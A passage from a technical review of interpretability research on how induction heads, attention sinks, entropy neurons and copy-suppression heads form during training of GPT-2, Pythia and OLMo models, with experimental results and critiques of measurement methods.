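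Aoyama and colleagues generated text from the word-pair statistics of web pages, set frequency and reliability to chosen values, and trained 60 small models. Reliability mattered more than frequency. A frequency of 0.1 with a reliability of 0.9 produces as many repeated pairs as the reverse, but induction heads formed only when reliability was 0.9. This makes sense because copying what came next last time is a poor strategy if it is usually wrong.

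They summarised the boundary between success and failure as:

reliability = 0.156 · frequency^−0.378

At a frequency of 0.5, the formula requires a reliability of about 0.20, and at a frequency of 0.1, about 0.37. These thresholds don't transfer to natural text. In 64-token passages from the web text used for the GPT-2 models, frequency averages 0.17 and reliability only 0.07. At that frequency the formula requires a reliability of 0.30, yet induction heads formed. One likely reason is that repetition in natural text is uneven. Names and set phrases repeat very reliably, while the artificial text used the same repetition rates for every token.

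The Pile, Pythia's training text, is unusually repetitive. In 2,048-token sequences split with GPT-2's tokenizer, its average reliability is 0.56, compared with 0.17 for the web text used to train the GPT-2 models and 0.31 for FineWeb, another web collection. This repetitiveness should have favoured a steep rise.

### Later dates in OLMo, and the timing of attention sinks

Xu also studied OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, a related mixture-of-experts model that uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token. Xu dates the induction circuits to 23 billion tokens in OLMo and 20 billion in OLMoE. Both models process more tokens per step than most of the GPT-2 runs, but this doesn't explain such late dates. Judging by their step numbers, OLMo processes about 2.1 million tokens per step, as Pythia does, and OLMoE processes about 4.2 million. For context lengths of 2,048 or 4,096, the equation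 predicts onset at 0.7 to 0.9 billion tokens in OLMo and 1.1 to 1.3 billion in OLMoE.

The table compares these predictions with the first checkpoint at which Xu found each milestone. Here, an attention sink is a head that attends mostly to the first token.

| Model | Predicted start of induction | First checkpoint examined | At least three induction heads | 10% of heads are sinks | 50% of heads are sinks |
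|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 0.9 billion | 0.002 billion | 6.3 billion | 6.3 billion | 300 billion |
| OLMo 1B | 0.7–0.9 billion | 2 billion | 23 billion | 264 billion | 264 billion |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 1.1–1.3 billion | 20 billion | 20 billion | 41 billion | 419 billion |

The OLMoE observations are consistent with the equation's prediction. The induction heads were already present at the first public checkpoint, at 20 billion tokens, so they could have formed at any earlier time, including the predicted one.

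For OLMo, much of the gap between the equation's date and Xu's comes from how each defines formation. Xu's milestone requires three heads with a selectivity of at least 50, which is as many as the finished OLMo model has. On Xu's 256-token sequences, a selectivity of 50 means that roughly 16 to 20 percent of a head's attention goes to the correct token. The equation dates the start of the rise in a single head. One of Xu's analyses implies that the first OLMo head passed the threshold at about 2 billion tokens, and another implies about 10 billion. The public checkpoints can't confirm the equation's date because it is earlier than the first of them.

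The training text could also have contributed. If OLMo's text was less repetitive than the Pile, its induction heads might have started to form on time but strengthened more slowly. Xu reports that both models were trained on DCLM, a web-text collection whose repetition Aoyama and colleagues didn't measure. But the GPT-2 models they trained on web text with very low reliability formed induction heads within a billion tokens, so low repetition probably can't explain a 20-billion-token delay by itself.

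Xu concludes that attention sinks take 10 to 20 times as many tokens to form as induction circuits in OLMo and OLMoE. That ratio treats sinks as formed only when they make up half of all heads. With a threshold of 10 percent, the ratio in OLMoE falls from 21 to 2, though the true ratio could be larger because the model's induction heads may have formed long before 20 billion tokens. The order is clearer in OLMo, where sinks made up only 7 percent of heads at 117 billion tokens and 70 percent at the next checkpoint examined, at 264 billion.

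In Pythia 1B, it is unclear whether induction or the first sinks appeared first. Xu found that no heads were sinks at step 512 and 11 percent were at step 3,000, the next checkpoint counted. Induction was already strong at step 1,000, between those two counts.

The null space that entropy neurons write into may have developed for attention sinks. If so, the neurons would form well after induction heads in a model like OLMo, unless the null space starts to form before many heads become sinks. Measuring the singular values of OLMo's unembedding matrix after 23, 117 and 264 billion training tokens would be a simple way to check.

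### Entropy neurons in repeated text

The evidence linking induction heads to entropy neurons comes from the fully trained GPT-2 Small. Stolfo and colleagues again gave the model 100-token passages, each followed by an exact copy. As expected, the model's loss and entropy fell sharply during the copy. The average activation of four of the six entropy neurons they studied also changed substantially. Among all neurons in the last layer, entropy neurons had the largest changes.

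Neuron 11.2378 had the strongest effect on the predictions. When Stolfo and colleagues capped its activation during the second copy at its average during the first, entropy fell by up to 70 percent. The neuron therefore makes the model considerably less confident during repetition. This helps little when the copy is exact, but repeats in ordinary text often break off, as in the "Mrs Potter" example.

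The effect was smaller in natural text. In 1,000 web passages where a six-token sequence occurred twice, Stolfo and colleagues found that capping the neuron reduced entropy by up to 20 percent. The length of the repeat probably explains the difference, since this neuron's activation increases as the repetition continues. Another entropy neuron, 11.2870, is instead very active on the first few tokens of a repeat, when a continued repeat is least certain, and less active afterwards.

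### The causal link from induction heads

A neuron that is active during repetition might be responding to something other than induction heads. To test this, Stolfo and colleagues selected L5H1 (layer 5, head 1), L5H5 and L6H9, the three heads in GPT-2 Small with the highest prefix-matching scores. They forced each head to attend only to the first token, which largely switches off its response to repetition while leaving the rest of the model unchanged.

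Switching off L5H1 alone reduced the average activation of neuron 11.2378 from about 9 to about 4. Switching off L5H5 or L6H9 alone made little difference, but switching off both together with L5H1 brought the activation close to its level on the first copy. Switching off other heads in layers 5 and 6 that had low prefix-matching scores had little effect. Overall, induction heads had a substantial causal effect on five of the six entropy neurons.

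To test what kind of information the neurons receive, Stolfo and colleagues replaced an induction head's output with its average output during repetition. This removes information about which token to copy but preserves any general indication that text is repeating. When they did this to L5H1, neuron 11.2378's activation fell only from about 9 to about 8, so most of its response seems to come from the general indication of repetition.

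However, that indication isn't enough by itself. Adding the same average output during the first copy, where nothing repeats, hardly changed the neurons' activations. Stolfo and colleagues suggest that later layers may combine this output with that of duplicate-token heads, which attend to earlier occurrences of the current token.

The effect of induction heads on entropy neurons is also mostly indirect. Of the six neurons, only 11.2870 received a strong direct contribution from the induction heads. For the other five, the direct contribution often had the opposite sign from the heads' overall effect. The last-layer attention head L11H8 and the MLPs in layers 8 to 10 contributed more directly, so they may convert the induction heads' output into a form that activates the neurons.

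### What this implies about the order of formation

Neuron 11.2378 probably could not respond to repetition in this way before GPT-2 Small had working induction heads. Its response may have developed even later, because it also seems to depend on the layers between those heads and the neuron. A weaker response could have appeared earlier if duplicate-token heads formed first, since they can detect a repeated token without the two-step induction circuit.

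The neuron also lowers confidence in text that doesn't repeat, as in the "otherapy" example, so it could have formed before induction heads began to activate it. Alternatively, it might have formed because induction heads introduced overconfident copying. Ablations in a finished model can't distinguish between these histories, because they show only what the neuron's activity depends on at the end of training.

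Applying the Pythia dates to this result also requires caution. Stolfo and colleagues found that the final normalisation accounts for about 30 to 40 percent of entropy neurons' effect in Pythia, compared with about 80 percent in GPT-2 Small. They didn't report the induction-head ablations for Pythia, so its entropy neurons may depend on induction heads to a different extent.

The GPT-2 checkpoints that Nandan and colleagues examined start too late to show induction heads forming. The earliest is from step 100,000, but the equation predicts that induction heads begin to form at about step 2,900, even with batches of just 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens.

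A study of entropy neurons across Pythia 410M or 1B checkpoints could test the connection directly. At each checkpoint, it could compare the activation of candidate entropy neurons on a passage and on an exact copy that follows it. It could then force the strongest induction heads to attend only to the first token and measure how much the neurons' activations change. Including ordinary text without repeats would show whether the neurons lowered confidence on such text before they began responding to repetition.

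Such a study should select the induction heads again at each checkpoint, because the heads that first activated an entropy neuron may not be the final ones. Xu compared the heads that first passed the selectivity threshold with those that passed it at the end of training. In all three models, only about a third of all these heads were in both groups. In Pythia 1B, three heads lost their induction role and had become attention sinks by the end of training. Ablating them reduced accuracy on an induction task by 10 percentage points when they first formed, but did not reduce it at the end of training.

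## Copy-suppression heads across Pythia checkpoints

Induction heads and other copying heads predict tokens that appeared earlier in the text, sometimes confidently and wrongly. A copy-suppression head reduces these mistakes by lowering the logit of a token the model is about to repeat. Researchers have tracked these heads through Pythia's training.

### How the head works in GPT-2 Small

The best-understood example is L10H7 (layer 10, head 7) in GPT-2 Small. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Copy Suppression*, illustrate it with the phrase "All's fair in love and", which should continue with "war":

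1. Earlier layers copy a word from the text, so the model starts to predict "love".
2. At the position of "and", L10H7 attends to the earlier "love", because the model is already predicting that token.
3. The head's output lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

McDougall and colleagues checked the third step using the model's weights. They calculated how the head would change every logit if it attended to a single token, and repeated this for the whole vocabulary:

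output circuit = W_U · W_OV · MLP₀(W_E)

Here W_E holds the token embeddings, MLP₀ is the first MLP layer, W_OV maps what the head reads to what it writes, and W_U is the unembedding matrix. The result is a square matrix with one column for each attended token. Each diagonal entry is the head's effect on the logit of the attended token itself. For 84.7 percent of tokens, this entry was among the ten most negative of the 50,257 in its column, compared with 0.02 percent expected by chance. Many of the exceptions were function words, such as "of" and "the".

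A similar calculation supports the second step. When the head's query was a token's unembedding vector, which represents a prediction of that token, the same token got the highest attention score 95.7 percent of the time. The head seems to match predictions to earlier tokens, because the match was much weaker when the query and key both used ordinary token representations. The comparison is needed because GPT-2 uses one matrix both to embed tokens and to produce logits, so the head could have produced the first result by simply matching similar vectors.

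### How much of the head's effect this explains

To find out how much of L10H7's behaviour is copy suppression, McDougall and colleagues removed everything else the head does. At each position, their ablation keeps the head's output from only the 5 percent of earlier tokens that the model predicts most strongly just before the head acts. From each of these outputs, it keeps only the part that lowers that token's own logit. Averages replace the rest. They call this copy suppression-preserving ablation (CSPA), and score a head by:

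CSPA score = 1 − D_CSPA / D_mean

D_CSPA is the KL divergence between the model's normal predictions and its predictions under this ablation. D_mean is the same divergence when an average replaces the head's whole direct contribution to the logits. A score of 1 means the preserved behaviour accounts for the head's entire direct effect.

L10H7 scored 0.769 on OpenWebText. Restricting only which tokens the head could draw on gave 0.952, while restricting only its output gave 0.811, so most of the unexplained effect is in the discarded parts of the output. Some of that effect is probably suppression of related words. For example, after attending to "prisons", the head can lower the logit of "prison".

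Replacing L10H7's direct contribution with an average raised the average loss by only about 0.010, from about 3.03. The head made the prediction worse almost as often as it made it better, but half of its total reduction in loss came from the 5 percent of positions where it had the greatest effect. In a sample of these positions, 80 percent met the study's criteria for copy suppression.

A high CSPA score does not prove that a head is a copy-suppression head. Many other heads in the last three layers of GPT-2 Small also kept more than half of their effect under these restrictions. Because the score is a proportion, a head that hardly affects the predictions can still score highly. Both weaknesses matter when researchers apply the score to partly trained models.

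### Lowering one logit instead of all of them

An entropy neuron shrinks all the logits by about the same factor, while a copy-suppression head mainly lowers one. The logits 4, 2 and 0 used earlier give the first token a probability of 0.87. Halving all three reduces this to 0.67. Lowering only the first logit, to 2.8, has nearly the same effect on the first token's probability, but it leaves the second token 7.4 times as likely as the third, whereas halving all the logits reduces that ratio to 2.7. Lowering the first logit below 2 would also change the top prediction, which cannot happen when all the logits shrink by the same factor.

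Copy suppression always lowers confidence in the suppressed token, but it can raise the model's overall confidence. The rate at which entropy H changes with the logit of token k is:

dH/dz(k) = −p(k) · (log p(k) + H)

Lowering a token's logit slightly therefore raises the entropy only if the token's probability is above exp(−H). In the example, H is 0.44 and this threshold is 0.64, so suppressing the first token makes the model less confident overall, while suppressing the second, which has a probability of 0.12, would make it more confident.

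On ordinary text, L10H7 mostly lowers confidence. McDougall and colleagues compared the entropy of the final prediction with and without each head's direct contribution. Most heads reduced entropy, while L10H7 raised it more than any other head. It also reduced the model's overconfidence, which they measured by comparing predicted probabilities with how often the predictions were right. (The paper also states that removing the head makes the model underconfident. This contradicts its own measurement, so the sentence probably has the direction reversed.)

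McDougall and colleagues did not settle why models develop copy-suppression heads, but suggested studying saved checkpoints to find out. One test they proposed was whether suppression heads form at the same time as other heads begin to copy. Pythia suits this test because they found copy suppression in several of its models. An earlier version of the paper, *Copy Suppression* (2023), describes it as weaker in Pythia than in GPT-2.

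### Scoring Pythia's heads during training

Tigges and colleagues measured how well Pythia models from 70M to 12B parameters performed the naming task and three other tasks throughout training. In models of up to 2.8B parameters, they also searched for each task's circuit at every checkpoint, requiring it to retain at least 80 percent of the model's performance. They then scored attention heads for four roles:

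| Type of head | What the score measures | When the behaviour emerges |
|---|---|---|
| Induction | Attention to the token that came next last time | Soon after 2 billion tokens |
| Successor | How often the head promotes the next item in a series, such as "Wednesday" after "Tuesday" | At a similar time |
| Name-mover | How often the head, if it attended fully to a name, would put that name among the top five logits | 2 to 8 billion tokens |
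| Copy-suppression | CSPA score on OpenWebText | Same period as name-movers, at varying speeds |

Step 1,000 is the first Pythia checkpoint after 2 billion tokens, so the date for induction heads fits the earlier evidence that they start forming before that step. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) also found them around step 1,000 in seven Pythia models, although it examined only eight checkpoints per model.

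Name-mover heads attend to the correct name in the naming task and copy it to the output. They appeared just before or while the models learned the task. Copy-suppression heads emerged over the same period, but their final strength varied much more between models. The three checkpoints in this range are too few to show whether copying or suppression came first.

Larger models did not necessarily develop the behaviour earlier. Models with 410M to 2.8B parameters learned the naming task fastest. The 6.9B and 12B models learned it at about the same rate as the 160M model, and the 70M model never learned it. Tigges and colleagues suggest that there may be a limit to how fast the heads can form, which would also limit how fast the models can learn the task.

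### The very low scores in Pythia 160M

The copy-suppression scores need particular caution. In the workshop version of the paper, the scale reaches about 0.4 in the plot comparing models but only about 0.006 in the plot of individual heads in Pythia 160M, although the appendix defines both as the CSPA score described above. If the Pythia 160M values are taken literally, copy suppression explains less than 1 percent of what any plotted head does on web text, compared with 77 percent for L10H7 in GPT-2 Small.

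The two plots may be consistent, since a curve that peaks at 0.006 would look flat on the larger scale. But the paper's rule for classifying heads requires a score above 0.1, and the paper labels L8H9 and L9H5 as copy-suppression heads in the finished 160M model despite their low scores. Either the smaller plot uses a different scale or the researchers didn't apply the threshold as described.

L8H9 clearly does suppress names. Dahiya and Blondin traced it back from the finished 160M model, where it strongly lowers the repeated name's logit. The low score could still be correct if this suppression is a small part of what the head does on ordinary text. The CSPA score also depends on which tokens the model appears to predict just before the head acts. McDougall and colleagues estimated these predictions with the logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream at that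 point. If the logit lens works poorly in the middle of Pythia 160M, the ablation will keep the wrong tokens and the score will be too low.

This makes the score a poor guide to when suppression begins in Pythia 160M. Small changes in the rest of the head's behaviour could move the score from 0.001 to 0.005, which might look like a clear rise on the plot. The ratio is also unstable early in training, when ablating a head barely changes the predictions and D_mean is close to zero.

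### Why choosing the earliest head gives early dates

The workshop version plots one head of each type per model: the head in the circuit that shows the behaviour earliest. This tends to make a type of head seem to form too soon. If ten heads develop a behaviour at different times, the first will always do so before the average date, even if it contributes very little and the model relies on others.

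Noise adds to the problem. Suppose each head has a 1 percent chance of crossing the threshold by accident at some early checkpoint, independently of the others. The chance that at least one head does so is 76 percent in Pythia 160M, which has 144 heads, and 98 percent in Pythia 410M, which has 384. The bias can therefore also make models with more heads appear to develop the behaviour earlier. Considering only heads in the circuit reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because the circuits are unreliable before the model can perform the task.

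The choice also affects the rest of the curve. If the earliest head later loses its role to another head, the curve falls even though the model still has the behaviour.

In the later version of the paper, Tigges and colleagues instead added up the scores of all heads in the circuit at each checkpoint. This sum doesn't depend on which head came first, and it stays level when one head replaces another of equal strength. Its drawback is that several weak heads can contribute as much as one strong head. In both versions, copy suppression emerges between about 2 and 8 billion tokens, so the finding doesn't depend entirely on the earliest head.

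Dahiya and Blondin traced one head back from the finished model, a method with the opposite bias. Even so, L8H9's attention to the repeated name rose within this same period.

### Why suppression can help or hurt in the naming task

Suppression has opposite effects on the naming task in different models. In GPT-2 Small, given the prompt "Mary and John went out, John gave a drink to", name-mover heads make "Mary" the leading prediction before L10H7 acts. L10H7 therefore attends to "Mary" and lowers its logit, which hurts performance but not enough to change the answer.

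Tigges and colleagues found that in Pythia, the model already strongly predicts both names before the suppression heads act. These heads mainly suppress the name that appears more often, which is the wrong answer, so they help the model choose the right one. The mechanism is the same in both cases, but the name that the rest of the model predicts at that stage differs. A head's effect on the task could therefore change during training even if the head itself did not.

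Not all of Pythia's suppression heads help, however. The 160M circuit that Tigges and colleagues describe includes L8H9, which suppresses the wrong name, and L9H5, which works against the correct one. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) found that suppression heads lowered the correct name's lead over the repeated name by about 1.1 logits in Pythia 410M, or 25 percent of the final lead, but by only 0.2 logits, or 5 percent, in Pythia 12B.

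Gupta and colleagues chose these heads by examining weights, much as McDougall and colleagues did. For a sample of 2,048 tokens, they tested how often the token the head attended to was the one it suppressed most, and how often predicting a token made the head attend to that token. They used two heads in every model. McDougall and colleagues suspect that larger models divide behaviour among more heads, so the effect at 12B may be small partly because uncounted heads also did some of the suppression.

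Dahiya and Blondin selected a head that helps with the naming task, while the heads that Gupta and colleagues measured in finished models make the correct name less likely. The two kinds of head may form at different times, even in the same model, which affects how we should compare studies of training.

### Heads change roles while the method stays the same

Different heads can still take over copy suppression after it has formed. The best evidence for this comes from other roles in Pythia 160M. Head L4H6 copied names between about 4 and 30 billion tokens of training, but Tigges and colleagues list it as an induction head in the finished model's circuit.

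L4H6 may not have changed roles completely. The induction score depends only on where a head attends, and the name-mover score only on what it would write if it attended to a name. L4H6 could therefore have kept an induction head's attention pattern throughout while its output changed. It is also important to measure attention and output separately for copy-suppression heads.

Attention heads can also change roles during training. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* examined function-vector heads, which carry information about the task shown by examples in a prompt. These heads appeared at around step 16,000 and gradually strengthened until the end of training. The paper concludes that they evolve from induction heads, so the head that is best at a task early in training may later do something else.

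Despite such changes, the general method for solving the naming task appears stable. In the finished 160M model, induction heads pass information about the repeated name to S-inhibition heads, which direct the name-movers towards the other name. The copy-suppression heads do not depend on the S-inhibition heads and act on the predictions directly.

Tigges and colleagues checked whether models from 160M to 2.8B parameters used this method throughout training. For each of the three steps, they replaced the relevant heads' outputs with their outputs on a prompt that had a different answer, and calculated what share of the total effect came from the expected head types. Name-mover and copy-suppression heads together accounted for over 70 percent of the direct effect on the answer. The shares for the other two steps were generally above 50 percent, and none of the three shares changed dramatically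 when heads gained or lost roles.

The stability of the first share doesn't show that copy suppression was stable. The share combines two types of head, so it could stay above 70 percent while name-movers became more important and suppression heads less important. It also sums the absolute values of effects, so a head that switched from helping to hurting might not lower it. The measurements begin only after every type of head is present in the circuit, so they cannot show the order in which the types formed.

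The set of components in the circuit was generally more stable in larger models, while in the 70M and 160M models it changed more abruptly between checkpoints. Tracing a single head back from the end of training is therefore less reliable in small models.

### Suppression after the first few thousand steps

Gupta and colleagues tracked suppression over a longer stretch of training in four models, with 410M, 1B, 1.4B and 6.9B parameters. They examined ten checkpoints of each model, from step 1,000 to step 143,000, and used 2,000 naming-task prompts to search for suppression heads anew at each one. A head had to pass the tests on its weights, attend to the correct name and reduce that name's lead. They set no minimum number of heads, so a checkpoint could have none.

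They added up how much these heads reduced the correct name's lead, and compared the total with a quantity they call the intermediate excess:

excess = (largest average lead after any layer) − (average lead after the last layer)

For example, if the correct name leads by 6 logits after layer 15 and by 4 logits at the end, the excess is 2. Later layers must have reduced the lead, and suppression heads are one possible cause.

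Suppression broadly followed the excess during training. Both grew in some periods, levelled off or declined after an earlier rise in others, and sometimes remained weak. This fits the idea that suppression heads develop to correct predictions that earlier layers have made too strong, but Gupta and colleagues did not intervene in training, so they can't say whether one caused the other.

The excess also depends on how it is measured. The finished models showed no average excess when the correct name's logit was compared with the average logit of all other tokens instead of the repeated name's logit. Later layers therefore narrow the gap between the two names without lowering the correct name relative to the rest of the vocabulary. Changes in the normalisation used to read intermediate layers also contribute to the apparent decline, so copy suppression can't explain all of it.

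These checkpoints add little evidence about when the heads first form because, in every model, the next checkpoint examined after step 2,000 is step 5,000, which is already past the period of 2 to 8 billion tokens. The measured suppression also depends on other heads retrieving the correct name. In the finished GPT-2 XL, suppression heads reduced the correct name's lead by 0.41 logits, and ablating the ten strongest heads that retrieve the correct name eliminated 0.32 of that. A suppression head whose weights had already formed could appear weak at an early checkpoint, or fail the selection test, because the model had not yet learned to copy the correct name.

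## Evidence that copying develops before suppression

Heads that copy names and heads that suppress them emerge in the same period of Pythia's training, and the checkpoints are too far apart to show directly which form first. Dahiya and Blondin therefore studied an early stage of training when Pythia models temporarily prefer the wrong name in the naming task. Heads that copy the repeated name already contribute to this preference, while the head that later suppresses that name has almost no effect.

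### The below-chance period

Dahiya and Blondin measured the correct name's lead, which is its logit minus the repeated name's logit. Accuracy is the share of prompts on which the lead is positive, so guessing would give about 0.5. They balanced the order of the names so that the answer couldn't be inferred from position. In all three main models, accuracy began near 0.5, fell well below it, and later rose to nearly 1.

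| Model | Step with lowest accuracy | Accuracy at that step | Average lead at that step | Average lead at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 2,000 | 0.317 | −0.75 | 3.79 |
| Pythia 410M | 2,000 | 0.293 | −0.70 | 3.09 |
| Pythia 1B | 1,000 | 0.363 | −0.54 | 3.23 |

The models were still getting better at predicting ordinary text. On a sample of the Pile, the 160M model's loss fell from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 3.14 at step 2,000 and 2.96 at step 3,000.

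The dip also appeared in all nine PolyPythia 160M runs that Dahiya and Blondin tested. Each run's lowest accuracy was between 0.147 and 0.363, with an average of 0.277. The dip persisted when the prompts changed. With new names and sentence templates, the official 160M model's accuracy at step 2,000 was 0.342. On 34 hand-written prompts with more varied syntax, it ranked the correct name higher only once. The 2.8B, 6.9B and 12B models also fell below chance.

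During the dip, the models had little confidence in the wrong answer. At step 2,000, the 160M model gave the repeated name an average probability of 0.024 and the correct name 0.012. On 98.7 percent of prompts, its top prediction was neither name.

Suppression at this stage would therefore have corrected the order of two unlikely tokens but might not have lowered the model's confidence. By the exp(−H) threshold given earlier, slightly suppressing a token with a probability of 0.024 raises the entropy only if the entropy is already above 3.74. If the model's entropy on these prompts was close to its average loss on ordinary text, 3.14, suppressing the repeated name would have made the model slightly more confident. The naming task can show when a head starts to lower the probability of a repeated name, but not when it starts to reduce overconfidence.

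The dip is compatible with Tigges and colleagues' finding that performance generally doesn't fall once a model begins to learn a task, because the dip comes before the models have learned to prefer the correct name. It is easy to miss in a plot of the whole training run because it covers only a few checkpoints, and a lead of −0.75 is close to zero compared with the final lead of nearly 4.

### Where the wrong preference comes from

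To find out which part of the prompt misled the early model, Dahiya and Blondin changed the residual stream at the repeated name's second mention. In layers 3 to 5 of the 160M model, they replaced it with the residual stream from a prompt with a different name in that position. This raised the average lead from −0.75 to 0.20 at step 2,000, but lowered it from 3.79 to −0.33 at the end of training.

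Random vectors of the same length had almost identical effects, so the change came from losing the original information rather than from adding a new name. The same information therefore hurt the early model and helped the finished one. Random replacements at three other positions also had large effects, but none changed from helpful to harmful.

The early model did carry information about whether the name had occurred before. In *Detection Without Suppression*, an earlier workshop version of the research, a simple classifier could read this from the residual stream with 99 percent accuracy during the dip, though it was already about 89 percent accurate when the model had random initial weights. Removing the direction that best distinguished repeated from new names lowered the 160M model's accuracy on the task from 0.317 to as low as 0.230, so this signal wasn't causing the model's errors.

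### Testing the copying heads

Dahiya and Blondin next looked for attention heads that made the early model prefer the repeated name. At the step with the lowest accuracy, they replaced the output of each head, one at a time. They kept a head as a candidate if replacing its output raised both the correct name's probability and its logit relative to that of the stronger wrong name (either the repeated name or an unrelated one). They then ranked the candidates on separate prompts and fixed the set before measuring any of the effects below.

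Dahiya and Blondin replaced each of these heads' outputs with that head's average output over many prompts in which no name was repeated. Using outputs from a single other prompt could have introduced a different name, which might have improved the result just by competing with the repeated one. They tested the effect on prompts that shared no names or templates with those used for the average.

The correct name's lead rose in every model. This shows that the heads' outputs were harmful, but not that the heads were copying a name.

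The second test changed the name that the heads read. An attention head copies information from earlier positions as value vectors. At the first mention of the repeated name, Dahiya and Blondin replaced only the selected heads' value vectors with those from a prompt that had a different name there. The prompt, including the second mention, stayed the same. If the heads were copying the name from the first mention, they should now promote the new one.

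They did in every model. The changes were largest in the official 160M model, where the original name's logit fell by 2.0 and the new name's rose by 2.3. The last column of the table gives the resulting change in the correct name's lead over the stronger of the two wrong names. It measures a different quantity from the column before it, so the two shouldn't be compared.

| Model | Heads in the set | Rise in lead with average outputs | Rise in lead over the stronger wrong name after the swap |
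|---|---|---|---|
| Official 160M | 21 of 144 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| Official 410M | 17 of 384 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| Official 1B | 22 of 128 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| Separately trained 160M | 12 of 144 | 0.18 | 0.41 |

The evidence for harmful copying is strongest in the official 160M model. Replacing the heads' outputs raised the lead by about as much as the early model's average deficit of 0.75, although the two figures come from different prompts. In the 410M model, the rise was less than half the deficit, so other parts of the network probably also contributed.

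Dahiya and Blondin also compared the selected heads with 200 sets of other heads from the same layers, matched on how they attended to the names and what they wrote. In the official 160M model, replacing a matched set raised the lead by at most 0.06, while replacing the selected heads raised it by 1.09 on the same prompts. In the separately trained model, replacing the best matched set raised the lead by 0.316, almost as much as the 0.319 for the selected heads. The name swap is therefore the better evidence of copying in that model.

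In all four models, Dahiya and Blondin found that two mentions of a name raised its logit by less than the sum of their separate effects. The shortfall was 1.05 logits in the official 160M model. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that the model gives a name an extra boost when two mentions match, because such a boost should make the combined effect larger than the sum.

L4H6 was one of the heads that most strongly promoted the repeated name in the official 160M model. Tigges and colleagues found that it acted as a name-mover from about the same point in training. Their score doesn't depend on which name a head attends to, so a head could count as a name-mover while promoting the wrong answer.

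The copying heads were only temporarily harmful. By the time accuracy had recovered, replacing them with their average outputs no longer gave a large or consistent benefit. In the official 160M model, the heads as a group eventually helped with the task.

### Tracing the suppressing head backwards

To find when suppression developed, Dahiya and Blondin began with the finished models. They replaced each head's output with an average and selected the head whose replacement most reduced the correct name's lead. This was L8H9 in the 160M model, L12H12 in the 410M model and L11H0 in the 1B model. Replacing the selected head in the 160M model reduced the lead from 3.79 to 1.13, but accuracy was still 0.78, so other parts of the network also supported the correct answer.

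They then examined the same head at earlier checkpoints. The table shows how much of L8H9's attention went to the second mention of the repeated name and the head's direct effect on that name's logit.

| Step | Attention to the second mention | Direct effect on the repeated name's logit |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.047 | −0.005 |
| 1,000 | 0.021 | −0.016 |
| 2,000 | 0.0088 | −0.034 |
| 3,000 | 0.849 | −1.338 |
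| 5,000 | 0.692 | −4.590 |
| 143,000 | 0.934 | −6.220 |

At step 2,000, the model already favoured the repeated name, so the head had something to suppress, but it barely responded to that name.

L8H9 seems to have learned where to attend before it learned to suppress strongly. Between steps 3,000 and 5,000, its attention fell while its direct effect more than tripled. The ratio of effect to attention was about −1.6 at step 3,000, −6.6 at step 5,000 and −6.7 at the end. This comparison is rough because the head also reads from other positions.

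The 410M model showed a similar delay. The selected head's attention to the second mention rose from 0.062 at step 2,000 to 0.722 at step 3,000, already above its final value of 0.336. The head's direct effect at step 3,000 was −0.25, 12 percent of its final value of −2.10. For the 1B model, Dahiya and Blondin took measurements only at step 1,000 and at the end of training. Attention rose from 0.014 to 0.527 and the direct effect went from −0.025 to −7.27, but two checkpoints aren't enough to determine when the change happened.

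### Moving the mature head into an early model

The early model may have lacked a working suppression head, or it may have had one that couldn't work because the rest of the network wasn't ready. To distinguish these possibilities, Dahiya and Blondin copied the selected head's weights from the finished model into the checkpoint with the lowest accuracy. They left all other weights unchanged, so the head had to work with the early model's activations.

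| Model | Average lead before | Average lead after | Accuracy after | Share of the gap to the finished model closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | −0.75 | 0.85 | 0.687 | 35 percent |
| Pythia 410M | −0.70 | 1.88 | 0.893 | 68 percent |
| Pythia 1B | −0.54 | 0.98 | 0.810 | 41 percent |

One mature head was enough to make all three early models prefer the correct name on average, so the rest of each network must already have provided much of the information the head needed. This is stronger evidence than the attention measurements, which can't show whether a working suppression head would have helped at that point.

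When Dahiya and Blondin multiplied the early head's output in the 160M model by 16, accuracy rose only from 0.317 to 0.363. The early head therefore differed from the mature one in what it computed, not just in how strongly it acted.

Copying arbitrary mature weights into an early model does little to close the gap. Transplanting eight randomly chosen heads closed only 11 percent of it in the 410M model and 6 percent in the 1B model, and widened it by 5 percent in the 160M model. However, the random choice excluded the 20 heads with the strongest direct contribution to the correct name, so important heads other than the suppressing head might also have helped. In the 410M model, transplanting eight of the strongest such heads along with the suppressing head closed 88 percent of the gap, compared with 68 percent for the suppressing head alone.

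### Whether the selected head suppresses copies in general

The selection method picked the head with the greatest effect on the naming task, but didn't test whether that head suppresses copied tokens in ordinary text. Tigges and colleagues also label L8H9 as a copy-suppression head in Pythia 160M, but their scores are very low, so it is unclear how much of its ordinary behaviour is copy suppression.

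Even within the naming task, L8H9 could lower the repeated name's logit itself, as copy-suppression heads do, or direct later heads towards the other name, as S-inhibition heads do. Replacing a head measures both effects together. The abstract of *Detection Without Suppression* attributes the late-developing contribution to S-inhibition heads. L8H9's strong direct effect on the repeated name's logit suggests that it suppresses the name itself, but it may do both.

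L8H9's attention doesn't settle whether it is a copy-suppression head either. A copy-suppression head attends to a token because the model is already predicting it, while an S-inhibition head responds to the name being repeated. Dahiya and Blondin replaced the output of the finished 160M model's first MLP layer with its output on a prompt where no name was repeated, and L8H9's attention to the second mention fell from 0.93 to 0.68. This shows that L8H9 responds to repetition, but a copy-suppression head might too, because repetition can change how strongly the model predicts the name.

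A more direct test would keep the text the same and change only how strongly the model predicts the repeated name before L8H9 acts. If the head suppresses copies, it should attend more to the name when the model predicts it more strongly. Repeating this test at steps 2,000, 3,000 and 5,000, on naming prompts and ordinary text, would show when general copy suppression begins.

### The run with closely spaced checkpoints

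At step 2,000, the 160M model had harmful copying heads but almost no activity in the later suppressing head. The gaps between official checkpoints therefore make the exact timing of these events more uncertain than their order.

The separately trained 160M model, which ran for 10,000 steps, shows the transition in more detail. Its checkpoints are 50 steps apart until step 3,000 and 200 steps apart after that (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026, *Pythia-160M Retrained (seed 42), dense checkpoints*). Accuracy was lowest at step 2,850, so most of the recovery came after the spacing widened.

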